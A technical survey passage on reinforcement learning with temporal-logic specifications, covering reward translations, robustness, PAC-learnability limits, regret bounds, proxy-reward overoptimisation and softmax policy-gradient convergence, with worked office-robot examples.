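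A penalty for leaving has the same problem. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1,000, B's return falls from 99.90 to about 98.90. If the leak is one in a billion, the penalty lowers B's return by only about 0.0001.

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which no penalty for bad states produces the intended behavior if the risk of getting trapped is too high. An agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state. One route passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p, and otherwise reaches the goal without entering one. Only the second route can satisfy the specification. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state makes the second route better if p is 0.1. If p is 0.3, no penalty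 makes it better, because the trapped agent is penalized at every step. A reward machine could penalize only the first bad state, but the penalty would still have to exceed 0.8p/(1 − p).

### Why a stricter tolerance does not help

With γ = 0.99, a designer could require a return within 0.05 of the optimum, which excludes B but not a robot that chooses B with probability 0.001 and A otherwise. That robot slips out with probability 0.00000001 per step, so its return is about 99.9999, but its probability of staying inside forever is still 0. Making B rarer brings the return arbitrarily close to 100 without changing that probability. So no ε′ above zero is small enough to exclude every such robot, even in this one environment with a known leak. Policy-gradient training commonly produces such policies, because the usual formulas for action probabilities give every action a probability above zero.

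If the designer considers only deterministic memoryless policies, a positive gap again separates the best from the next best, as in the threshold argument. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) uses such a gap in the probability of reaching a target. If such a policy falls short of the optimal probability by less than the gap, it must be exactly optimal. For the robot, the gap in return is about 0.1 when γ is 0.99. With a leak of one in a billion, it would be about 0.00001, so the designer again needs to know the size of the leak to choose the tolerance.

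Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, prove a bound that covers every policy, optimal or not. Their reward is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, and they discount only at those visits. Let V be a policy's return, and let O be the expected number of accepting visits in a run that eventually violates the formula. Then

|(1 − γ)V − satisfaction probability| ≤ O · ln(1/γ).

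If the designer knows an upper limit on O, they can bound how far a near-optimal policy's satisfaction probability falls below the best. A policy whose (1 − γ)V is within ε′ of the best has a satisfaction probability at most ε′ + O · ln(1/γ) below the best.

For G safe, every step inside the region is an accepting visit, so the bound applies directly to the robot. Under B, the robot spends an average of 100,000 steps inside before slipping out. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 1,005, which is useless as a bound because the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1. With γ = 0.999999, the right-hand side is 0.1, and the true difference is about 0.09.

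The robot that uses B one time in a thousand spends 100 million steps inside before it fails, and this number grows without limit as the robot uses B less often. Voloshin, Verma and Yue describe such policies as "indistinguishable from actual probability-optimal policies until the heat death of the universe". They also point out that computers can represent only finitely many policies because their precision is finite, so O has a maximum. That maximum can still be far too large for any practical discount factor.

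One way to exclude very small leaks is to assume a known lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, as Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) do in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*.

### Small errors about the environment

The robot's reward was simple, but Alur and colleagues prove that no translation can avoid the problem if it has to turn safety formulas into discounted rewards before the designer knows the transition probabilities. Their proof uses a second notion of robustness, which applies to a specification instead of a translation.

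Two environments are δ-close if they have the same states, actions, starting state and labels, and their transition probabilities differ by at most δ. A specification is robust if, for every environment M and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any policy that is optimal in a δ-close environment is ε-optimal in M. If a specification is robust, a designer can use a slightly wrong model of the environment and still get a good policy. A robust translation protects against a different error, where the policy's return is slightly below the optimum.

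Discounted rewards are robust specifications, according to a classical result called the simulation lemma. A small change in the probabilities takes many steps to have a large effect, and by then discounting has shrunk the rewards to almost nothing. In the robot's environment, changing the leak from 0 to 0.00001 lowers a return of 100 by only 0.1.

Safety formulas are not robust, as Littman and colleagues first showed. Alur and colleagues give a modified version of the argument as their Theorem 7, which is easy to restate for the office robot. Suppose the formula is G ¬decoration, and the robot stands next to some decorations with two options:

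- It can wait. It then stays where it is with probability p₁, and otherwise rolls onto a decoration.
- It can leave. It then rolls over a decoration with probability p₂, and otherwise gets through to an empty room where it can never break anything.

In environment M, both probabilities are 1. Waiting forever satisfies the formula with probability 1, and leaving violates it for certain. In environment M_δ, both probabilities are 1 − δ. A robot that waits forever eventually breaks a decoration, so its satisfaction probability is 0. A robot that leaves at once satisfies the formula with probability δ. Waiting first only adds a risk of breaking a decoration, so leaving at once is the only optimal behaviour.

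This is true however small δ is. If the real robot never slips but the designer's model includes a slip rate of one in a billion, the designer would compute a policy that drives straight over the decoration. That policy would satisfy the specification with probability 0 on the real robot, where the best achievable probability is 1.

### Why no robust translation exists

Theorem 8 of Alur and colleagues combines these two facts to show that no step-wise reduction from safety formulas to a robust specification, such as a discounted reward, can itself be robust. In a step-wise reduction, such as the product process, each step of the training environment uses at most one step of the original. The theorem assumes that the training environment has an optimal policy for the reward.

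The proof supposes that a robust reduction exists and applies it to the waiting robot.

1. The reduction cannot depend on the transition probabilities, so M and M_δ get the same reward. Since one training step uses at most one original step, the two training environments are also δ-close.
2. Take ε = 0.5. Because the reduction is robust, there is an ε′ such that every policy within ε′ of the best return in M satisfies the formula there with probability at least 0.5.
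3. Because the reward is a robust specification, there is a δ small enough that every reward-optimal policy for M_δ is within ε′ of the best return in M.
4. Take one of these reward-optimal policies for M_δ. By steps 2 and 3, it satisfies the formula in M with probability at least 0.5.
5. A robust reduction also preserves optimality, so the same policy is optimal for the formula in M_δ. It must therefore leave at once, which gives it a satisfaction probability of 0 in M. This contradicts step 4.

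The argument still works if a training step may use any fixed number of original steps. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a robust reduction from LTL to discounted rewards exists when that number has no limit. They warn that even if one exists, simulating one training step might take arbitrarily long.

The theorem does not rule out choosing a discount factor to suit a known environment. It also does not conflict with the robust translation to average rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, because the theorem requires a robust specification and average reward is not one. For example, under the average-reward machine for safety formulas, waiting forever earns an average of 1 in M and 0 in M_δ.

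The designer therefore has to choose between two kinds of fragility. With discounted rewards, a small error about the environment does little harm to the return, but a policy with a near-optimal return may satisfy the specification with probability 0. With average rewards, a policy with a near-optimal average also has a near-optimal probability of satisfying the specification, but a tiny error about the environment can make a policy with an average of 0 look optimal.

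### Tasks that end

No real robot runs forever, and B looks much less dangerous on a finite task. Over 1,000 steps, it slips out with probability 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, so it is close to optimal for the specification as well as for the reward.

How close depends on the leak and the length of the task, since the probability of slipping out within T steps is at most pT. A robot that makes one decision per second takes 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes and 86,400 in a day. Over that day, B slips out with a probability of about 58%. If a thousand robots each perform the 1,000-step task once, about ten will slip out.

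A finite task also makes a robust translation possible, but the tolerance may have to be very small. Suppose the robot earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for each of 1,000 steps inside the region. Every run that leaves the region loses at least 1, so a policy whose return is within ε of 1,000 leaves with probability at most ε. To guarantee a violation probability below 1%, the designer needs a return within 0.01 of 1,000, or one part in 100,000. A policy with a return of 999 might leave on the last step of every run, if some action allows it. If the robot instead earns a single reward of 1 for finishing a run without leaving, a policy's return equals its probability of satisfying the specification. A return of 0.99 then means a 99% chance of staying inside, but the agent gets no feedback until the run ends.

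Another response is to change the specification so that late violations count for less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL in which "always safe" has the value 1 − λⁿ if the first violation comes at step n, and 1 if there is none. With λ = 0.99, a run that becomes unsafe at step 1,000 has a value of about 0.99996. A and B are both rightly near-optimal for this specification, because the designer has chosen to treat violations after a few hundred steps as hardly mattering. The geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues has a similar effect, because it gives each temporal operator a random deadline, so that "always safe" means safe until the deadline passes.

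A fixed deadline is simpler, but it can make different formulas equivalent. Alur, Bastani and colleagues note that on finite runs, "infinitely often" and "eventually always" both reduce to a condition on the last step. G F mail and F G mail would then both require only that the robot is at the mail when time runs out.

### Partial credit on a reward machine

A near-optimal return can also be misleading on a task that takes only a few steps, depending on how the reward machine divides the reward. The machine for the coffee errand avoids this problem because it gives reward only on delivery. Delivery took at least four moves in the earlier example, so with γ = 0.9 a policy's return is at most 0.729 times its probability of completing the errand. A policy within 0.01 of the optimum therefore completes it at least 98.6% of the time.

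Rewards that arrive only at the end are hard to learn from, so designers often reward intermediate progress too. Suppose a robot has to collect 19 parcels and then lock the storeroom, and a reward machine gives a reward of 0.05 for each of these 20 stages, without discounting. The highest possible return is 1, and a policy that achieves it completes the task on every run. But a policy that collects all the parcels and never locks the door has a return of 0.95, even though it never completes the task.

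If the last stage carries a share α of the total reward, an unfinished run earns at most 1 − α. A policy that completes the task with probability c then has a return R of at most 1 − α(1 − c), which gives

c ≥ 1 − (1 − R)/α.

With α = 0.05, a return of 0.99 guarantees a completion probability of 80%, and a return of 0.95 guarantees nothing.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) use this type of reward in *ViStep-RL* to train agents on long visual tasks, such as reading text in a series of images and later identifying the image that contained a given word. A program checks which subgoals the agent has achieved, and the agent earns reward when the verified share rises. They prove that a run without a verified final answer earns at most 1 minus the answer's share of the progress reward.

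Partial credit helped their training. The larger of their two models completed 60.0% of the test tasks with it, compared with 48.5% after standard training on the final answer alone. But a model can score much higher on progress than on completion. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they tested without this training, scored 29.0% on their measure of progress through the subgoals and completed only 2.5% of the tasks.

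The designer of the parcel task can narrow the gap by moving reward to the last stage. If locking the door is worth 0.5, a policy with a return of 0.95 must complete the task on at least 90% of runs. Each parcel then earns only about 0.026, roughly half as much as before, which weakens the early feedback that partial credit was meant to provide.

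## What can be guaranteed when training stops after finitely many samples

The bounds for near-optimal policies assume a known shortfall. If a policy's return is within ε′ of the best, its satisfaction probability is at least a certain value. A designer who stops training does not know the shortfall, because the best achievable return depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Designers therefore have to rely on a guarantee about the learning algorithm, and some of these guarantees imply nothing about the policy the algorithm has produced at any particular time.

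### Convergence, PAC and regret

A learning algorithm produces a sequence of policies, where πₙ is the policy the designer gets by stopping after n samples (observed moves). Convergence in the limit means that, with probability 1, the score of πₙ approaches the best score as n grows. This places no condition on the score of πₙ for any particular n. A convergent algorithm would still converge if someone altered it to output the worst possible policy for the first billion samples.

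A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee applies after a known, finite number of samples. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A formula gives the required number of samples N, which depends on ε, δ, the specification and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. After N samples, the policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee has to allow for failure because the samples may happen to be unrepresentative.

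Alur and colleagues use a variant in which N limits how many policies in the whole infinite sequence fail to be ε-optimal. These bad policies can appear at any time, so the last policy before training stops may be one of them. A designer can address this by training for 100N steps and picking one of the resulting policies at random. If the limit holds, at most 1% of those policies are bad.

Regret is the sum of the shortfalls over all training episodes, and an algorithm is regret-free if the average shortfall per episode approaches 0. Suppose the best satisfaction probability is 1, and an algorithm uses a perfect policy except in square-numbered episodes (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), when it uses one that always fails. After a million episodes its regret is 1,000, an average of 0.001 per episode. But a million is a square number, so a designer who stops there and keeps the latest policy gets one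 that always fails. Picking one of the million policies at random would reduce the chance of getting a failing policy to 0.1%.

### Two environments that produce the same data

Of these guarantees, PAC is the one a designer would want, and Yang and colleagues prove that it is unavailable for most LTL formulas. An office robot with two jammed doors illustrates their argument. The formula is F office. At each step the robot pushes one door, and with probability p the door opens and the robot rolls through. One door leads to the office and the other to a cellar with no way out. The office is behind the left door in environment 1 and behind the right door in environment 2.

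In either environment, the best policy always pushes the correct door and reaches the office with probability 1. Under any policy, some door eventually opens, and the robot ends in the office in exactly one of the two environments. A policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add to 1. If ε is below 0.5, no policy is ε-optimal in both.

As long as no door has opened, the data from the two environments are identical, and the algorithm can only guess. In at least one of the environments it then fails with probability at least 1/2. The chance that no door opens in N pushes is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the overall failure probability in that environment is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, which gives

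N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is 0.000001. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so any N that the designer fixes in advance is too small for some p. For example, with 10,000 pushes and p = 0.00001, there is a 90% chance that neither door has opened, and the algorithm fails in one of the environments with probability at least 0.45.

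A better simulator does not help, because the proof covers even algorithms that can place the robot in any state and sample any action there, which is more than a robot in a real building can do.

### Only formulas with a deadline are learnable

The same bound applies to every LTL formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. Yang and colleagues show that each such formula has a pattern of labels that can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula holds. For G ¬decoration, the pattern is a run without breakages. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but a single breakage after any number of repetitions violates it. For G F mail, the pattern can be constant mail, which satisfies the formula if it continues forever but not if the mail stops permanently at some point.

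In the general proof, the robot sees the pattern while it waits for a door to open. One door then leads to a continuation that satisfies the formula, and the other leads to a continuation that violates it. Learning the formula in these environments is at least as hard as learning which door leads to the office.

The remaining formulas are called finitary. For each of them there is a horizon H such that the first H steps of a run settle whether it satisfies the formula. "Reach the office within 100 steps" is finitary. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. For the positive half, they form the product with an automaton, give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and apply an existing algorithm for tasks of fixed length. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it needs at most

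|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε

samples, where |S| is the number of states in the product and |A| the number of actions. This limit can be far too high to be useful. For the 108-square office with H = 100 and ε = 0.1, the second term is about 5 × 10¹³, even before multiplying the squares by the automaton's states. The automaton can itself be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The algorithm may do much better than this in practice, but the theorem does not promise that it will.

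### How existing algorithms depend on the unknown probability

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the problem appears with published methods. They tested 15 algorithms, combining five reward schemes, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, with three learning methods. One test environment was the choice between two actions just described, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. The other was a grid with traps and "sticky" squares, where the robot fails to move with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9.

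For each setting, the success rate was the fraction of repeated training runs in which the learned policy's satisfaction probability came within 0.1 of the best. With Q-learning and the scheme that uses two discount factors, this rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. Smaller values of p moved the curve towards larger sample counts. The other algorithms and the grid gave similar results.

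The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially. However, p fell by a factor of about 3.2 from each setting to the next, so growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would also multiply the number by a constant each time. The experiments show that someone who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies, or therefore whether 10,000 samples are plenty or far too few. They don't show that the algorithms fail, because the researchers chose learning rates and exploration settings that let all the algorithms converge within 100,000 steps.

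### The same limit for safety

Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result (Theorem 9), that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. It covers less than Yang and colleagues' theorem, which applies to each non-finitary formula separately, but it uses the more lenient definition that counts only bad policies.

Suppose the robot can stay in a hall or move to a side room that it can't leave, and the formula is G ¬decoration. In environment 1, the robot never breaks a decoration in the hall, but in the side room it breaks one with probability δ at each step. In environment 2, the risks in the two rooms are swapped. Any policy that is ε-optimal in one environment, with ε below 0.5, is far from optimal in the other.

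Suppose that, in either environment, an algorithm has a 90% chance of outputting at most N bad policies. Let δ be small enough that the robot has a 90% chance of breaking nothing while the algorithm outputs its first 2N + 1 policies. For N = 1,000, a δ of one in 20,000 is enough. In each environment, there is then at least an 80% chance that the robot breaks nothing in that time and that at least N + 1 of those policies are good.

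Without a breakage, the algorithm receives the same data in both environments. Since 80% and 80% add up to more than 100%, some sequence of 2N + 1 policies must contain N + 1 that are good in environment 1 and N + 1 that are good in environment 2. No policy is good in both, so the sequence would need at least 2N + 2 policies, which is a contradiction.

The theorem also rules out PAC algorithms for average rewards, because an average reward can represent a safety formula exactly. Discounted rewards do have efficient PAC algorithms. A designer can therefore know in advance how many samples are enough for a near-optimal discounted return, but not for a near-optimal average reward. However, LTL translates robustly to average rewards, not to discounted ones.

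### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

Both proofs rely on events that can be arbitrarily rare. If the designer knows a lower bound p_min on every non-zero transition probability, the robot can eventually rule such events out. A door that can open at all then opens with probability at least p_min, so the chance of seeing it stay shut n times is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. For p_min = 0.001, about 4,600 failed pushes establish with 99% confidence that the door never opens. Palasamudram and colleagues list two other quantities that make PAC learning possible:

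- The mixing time is roughly how long a policy must run before its behaviour settles into a long-run pattern. With a known limit on it, a finite run is representative of an infinite one.
- The expected conditional distance is the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. If this is at most 50 for the best policy, then at most 1% of its successful runs take more than 5,000 steps. F office is then almost equivalent to "office within 5,000 steps", which is finitary.

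For formulas such as G F mail, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, determine almost exactly how much data is needed. They assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Their bound uses B, a limit on the average time before a run enters the set of states where it will stay for good, and p, a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities inside the sets of states that the agent can choose never to leave. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, each state-action pair needs

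1/p + B/ε²

samples. With p = 0.001, B = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 11,000 per pair, or about 4.8 million for the 432 pairs of the office floor. By the same rough count, the earlier bound of Voloshin, Le and colleagues needs about 12 billion per pair.

Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better, and that knowing B alone is not enough. Suppose one action takes the robot to a room with constant mail half the time and to a dead end otherwise. The other action takes it to a corridor where a hatch to the mail opens with probability β at each attempt, and the robot can always return to the corridor. If β is 0, the first action is best and satisfies G F mail with probability 0.5. For any β above 0, the second action satisfies it with probability 1. In both cases the robot reaches its final set of states within a few steps, so B is small, but telling a small positive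 β from 0 takes about 1/β samples.

The designer has to find values for these quantities. The author of a simulator can read p_min from the code, but in a real building there is no guaranteed lower limit on the chance that a robot's wheel slips.

The alternative is to change the specification. Adding a deadline makes it finitary. Fixing the discount factors below 1 turns the reward schemes for LTL into ordinary discounted rewards, for which PAC algorithms exist. The guarantee then applies to the specification with the deadline or to the discounted return, not to the original formula.

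A designer can also accept whatever tolerance the data support. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) that runs for a set time and returns a policy and a tolerance ε. This ε can be 1, which every policy satisfies, but the designer then at least knows that the data were insufficient. The algorithm still needs p_min as an input.

### Guessing the smallest probability

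Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm guesses the smallest probability, p_min, instead of needing to know it. The algorithm learns to reach a target, which is the main part of learning to satisfy any LTL formula once the agent knows the states from which it can do so with certainty. It runs in stages k = 1, 2, 3, …, each with four steps. In stage k, it sets the tolerance, the failure probability and its guess for p_min all to 1/2ᵏ.

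1. The agent runs many simulations, mostly taking the actions that looked best in the previous stage and sometimes random ones. It counts how often each action led to each state.
2. It turns the counts into cautious estimates by subtracting a margin from each observed frequency. If a move succeeded in 9,000 of 10,000 attempts, the margin for 99% confidence is about 0.016, so the estimate is 0.884.
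3. It looks for sets of states where it could circulate forever. It treats such a set as closed under the actions that stay inside if it has tried them often enough that an exit with probability 1/2ᵏ would almost certainly have shown up. It then merges the set into a single state.
4. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target from each state. The probability left over by the cautious estimates counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper one. The policy takes the actions with the highest upper bounds.

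Once 1/2ᵏ is below the true p_min, the assumptions of the PAC theorem hold. With enough simulations, each stage then returns a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Once 1/2ᵏ is also below the gap between the best and second-best deterministic memoryless policies, a policy that close to the best must be optimal. As with the algorithm of Le and colleagues, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, so after some stage every policy is optimal.

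Unlike Le and colleagues, Palasamudram and colleagues express the decisive stage through properties of the environment. They prove that if D is the largest common denominator needed to write the transition probabilities of any one action as fractions, the gap between two policies with different values is at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

For the office floor with D = 10, this is about 10⁻¹¹⁸⁹, and 1/2ᵏ does not fall below it until around stage 3,950. The true gap may be far larger, but the designer cannot compute it without the transition probabilities.

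### Can a user recognise the decisive stage?

The algorithm does not indicate when it has reached this stage, and its bounds can be misleading. The robot in the earlier example can take a corridor, which leads to the office with probability 0.9, or push a jammed door, which opens with probability 0.001 at each push and so leads there with probability 1 if the robot keeps pushing. In stage 5, the assumed smallest probability is 1/32. If the algorithm accepts a 1% error in step 3, it will conclude after about 145 failed pushes that the door never opens. The chance that the door stays shut for that many pushes is 86%.

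The algorithm then sets both bounds for the door to 0 and chooses the corridor. With enough data, the corridor's lower and upper bounds close in on 0.9, and the result looks certain even though the best probability is 1. This mistake becomes unlikely only in stage 10, where the assumed probability is 1/1,024 and the test requires about 4,700 pushes. A narrow gap between the bounds is therefore evidence of a good policy only if the assumed probability is below p_min, and the user doesn't know whether it is.

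The required number of simulations is also too large to run in practice. For a smallest probability of 0.1, the fourth stage is the first adequate one. With 108 states, four actions and a 10% rate of random actions, the proof allows for a chance as low as 10⁻³⁰³ that a single simulation includes the rarest transition. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number "astronomically large" and replace it in their program with one that grows with the square of k and with the number of states found so far. Their program stops when the gap between the bounds shrinks by no more than a chosen threshold. The theorem covers neither the replacement number nor this stopping rule.

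They tested the program on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. For these models the best achievable probability is known, so they could check the learned policies. A selection of the results:

| Benchmark | States | Transitions seen | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage when policy settled | Samples by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 71.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
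| Dining Philosophers | 956 | 35.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 2.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 48.4% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 92.5% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

The policy settled at stage 2 in the median benchmark, far sooner than the theory requires. On Dining Philosophers, the bounds only began to converge around stage 16. Between those stages, the program had an optimal policy, but its bounds were too far apart to confirm it. The researchers knew it was optimal because they already had the answer. The Zeroconf result, one of the nine, is uninformative because the best probability is 0.00 to two decimal places, so almost any policy would match it.

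Wagner and colleagues describe a similar method that doesn't require known limits. After N samples per state-action pair, they assume B = N^(1/4) and aim for ε = N^(−1/4). With 10,000 samples, B = 10 and ε = 0.1, and with 100 million, B = 100 and ε = 0.01. The policies converge to the optimum with probability 1, but again the user cannot tell when the assumed B has passed the true one.

### What a regret bound adds

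Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani take the regret approach in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024). Their algorithm bounds the total shortfall after a finite number of episodes. For general LTL formulas, it must first learn which transitions are possible, which requires the smallest transition probability as an input.

Palasamudram and colleagues consider a regret-free guarantee much weaker than their own, because a regret-free algorithm may output non-optimal policies infinitely often. That is correct for a user who can train forever, but a finite regret bound can be more useful to someone who has to stop. If the regret after a million episodes is at most 1,000, a policy picked at random from those episodes has an expected shortfall of at most 0.001, and the probability that its shortfall exceeds 0.1 is at most 1%. The staged algorithm provides no comparable bound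 for any stage the user can identify.

Such a bound is on the number of episodes, so it is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which is about the number of moves. With the two jammed doors, one episode is enough to learn which door leads to the office, provided it continues until a door opens. That episode takes 1,000 pushes on average if p is 0.001 and a million if p is 0.000001. A designer can therefore know how many episodes are enough without knowing how long they will take.

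### Stopping early on purpose

If the reward only approximates what the designer wants, a policy that falls short of the optimum may be better than the optimal one. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) found that in simulated environments, training on an imperfect reward, the proxy, often raised the true return at first and lowered it after some point.

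Their geometric explanation describes each policy by a list of numbers, one per state-action pair, giving the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its state-action pair, so it is a linear function of the list. The lists for all possible policies form a region with flat sides, and training moves the policy through this region in the direction that increases the proxy return.

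Suppose the directions in which the proxy and the true reward increase differ by at most θ. If training moves at an angle α to the proxy's direction, it moves at an angle of at most α + θ to the true reward's direction, so the true return rises as long as α + θ is below 90°. In the interior of the region, training can move straight in the proxy's direction, with α = 0. When training reaches a boundary, it has to move along it, and α grows. The stopping rule is to end training once α reaches 90° − θ, which happens when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance falls to sin θ times its maximum.

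With θ = 30°, training should stop when the rate of gain in proxy return falls below half its maximum. Suppose training reaches a boundary and can continue only at 70° to the proxy's direction. The proxy return would still rise, but at 34% of the maximum rate, so the rule stops training. If the true reward lies 30° from the proxy on the far side, the angle between it and the new direction is 100°, and continuing would lower the true return. If it lies 30° away on the near side, the angle is only 40°, and continuing would raise the true return. The rule can therefore stop training too soon, because it protects against the worst case within θ. The designer must also know an upper bound on θ, which measures how wrong the proxy reward is.

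A low average error on data does not guarantee such a limit. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) examines this problem for rewards that a model has learned from examples. Suppose the examples contain 10,000 moves, and only one of them takes the robot onto a balcony. If the model overrates that move by 10 and is right about all the others, its average error is 0.001. A policy that is optimal for this model may go to the balcony at every opportunity, and the model overrates that move by 10 each time.

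If the data distribution covers all the relevant behaviour, a small enough error in the learned reward provably guarantees that its optimal policy is close to truly optimal. How small the error must be depends on the coverage. But for any error level fixed in advance, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model achieves that error and still has an optimal policy that performs badly.

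Stopping early can help here because a policy that has changed little still behaves much as it did in the examples, where the model is accurate. For the same reason, developers who train language models from human feedback often penalize moving away from the starting policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that the mismatch can persist even with such a penalty.

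## How policies get stuck before reaching the optimum

Because policy-gradient training moves in small steps, it can stall far below the optimum even if it has all the data it could use and computes every step exactly.

### Local optima, plateaus and rewards that never arrive

A policy at a local optimum has a lower return than some distant policy, but no small change to it raises the return, so more data and longer training do not help.

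On a plateau, some small change to the policy would raise the return, but by so little that training makes almost no progress. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a row of H + 2 states and a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of the four actions leads forward and the others lead back. If the forward action's probability is below 1/4 in every state, the gradient's length is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for large H. With H = 600, this bound is less than 10⁻⁷¹, while the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum.

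In an exploration failure, the agent never receives the reward during training. A robot that picks its moves at random completes the coffee errand in its first four moves about once in 256 attempts. If an errand needs 20 moves and only one of the four directions is right each time, the chance is about one in a trillion, so a million training runs would almost certainly all fail. With a return of 0 on every run, every policy-gradient update is 0 and the policy does not change.

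All three produce a flat training curve, but they need different remedies. An exact gradient would in principle fix the exploration failure, since the true gradient is above zero, but it would leave the robot on a plateau.

### Why a rare good action stays rare

The usual formula for action probabilities is the softmax, which gives each action a parameter θₐ and a probability proportional to e^θₐ. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards r₁ and r₂. Let Δ = r₁ − r₂ be positive, and let π be the probability of the better action. The expected reward is

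J = πr₁ + (1 − π)r₂ = r₂ + πΔ.

Raising θ₁ slightly raises π at the rate π(1 − π), so

dJ/dθ₁ = π(1 − π)Δ.

The slope for θ₂ is the same with a minus sign. When π is close to 0, the slope is too, however large Δ is, because an action that the policy almost never takes has little effect on the average reward.

With a learning rate α, each update raises a small π by about 2αΔπ². It therefore takes roughly 1/(2αΔπ₀) updates to make the better action common if it starts at π₀. For α = 0.4 and Δ = 1, the exact update rule gives:

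| Starting probability of the better action | Updates until it reaches 1/2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 17 |
| 0.01 | about 140 |
| 0.001 | about 1,270 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.25 million |

A third action can make the delay much worse. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran exact updates on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

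The gradient for each action is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the bad start the average is 0.149, so the gradient is 0.01 × 0.851 ≈ 0.009 for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751 ≈ 0.038 for the second-best. The second-best action's probability grows faster and soon dominates. The average reward is then close to 0.9, and the best action is rare and only 0.1 better than average. The training curve levels off at about 90% of the best reward, and someone watching it might reasonably conclude that training had finished.

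### What the convergence proofs promise

Mei's bad start did eventually lead to the optimum. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for policies stored in a table, softmax policy gradient converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough, and training has some positive probability of starting from each state. Most training starts from a single state, such as ((4,6), q₀) in the coffee errand, so it does not meet the last condition.

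Mei and colleagues added a bound on how fast training converges. With a single state and α = 0.4, the shortfall after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. If c is 0.01, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only after a million updates. If training starts with K equally likely actions, the shortfall is at most 5K²/t, so with four actions the same guarantee takes 8,000 updates.

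The bound for many states also shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies that factor by 10¹². The bound still contains c, whose size depends on the environment and the course of training.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how much c can hide. For every γ above 0.96, they construct environments in which training needs at least

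(c₁/α) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The number of updates is doubly exponential in 1/(1 − γ). Other conditions are favourable: the gradients are exact, no state has more than three actions, and both the starting states and the initial actions are uniformly random.

The construction contains a chain of key states whose number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Each takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes about 32,000, and the next two at the same spacing take 5.6 million and 13 billion. The softmax formula suggests how such delays can compound. An action can look worse than the alternatives while the policy is still poor in the states it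 leads to, and training then lowers the action's probability. Once the action looks best, its probability may take longer to recover than the action took to reach that point.

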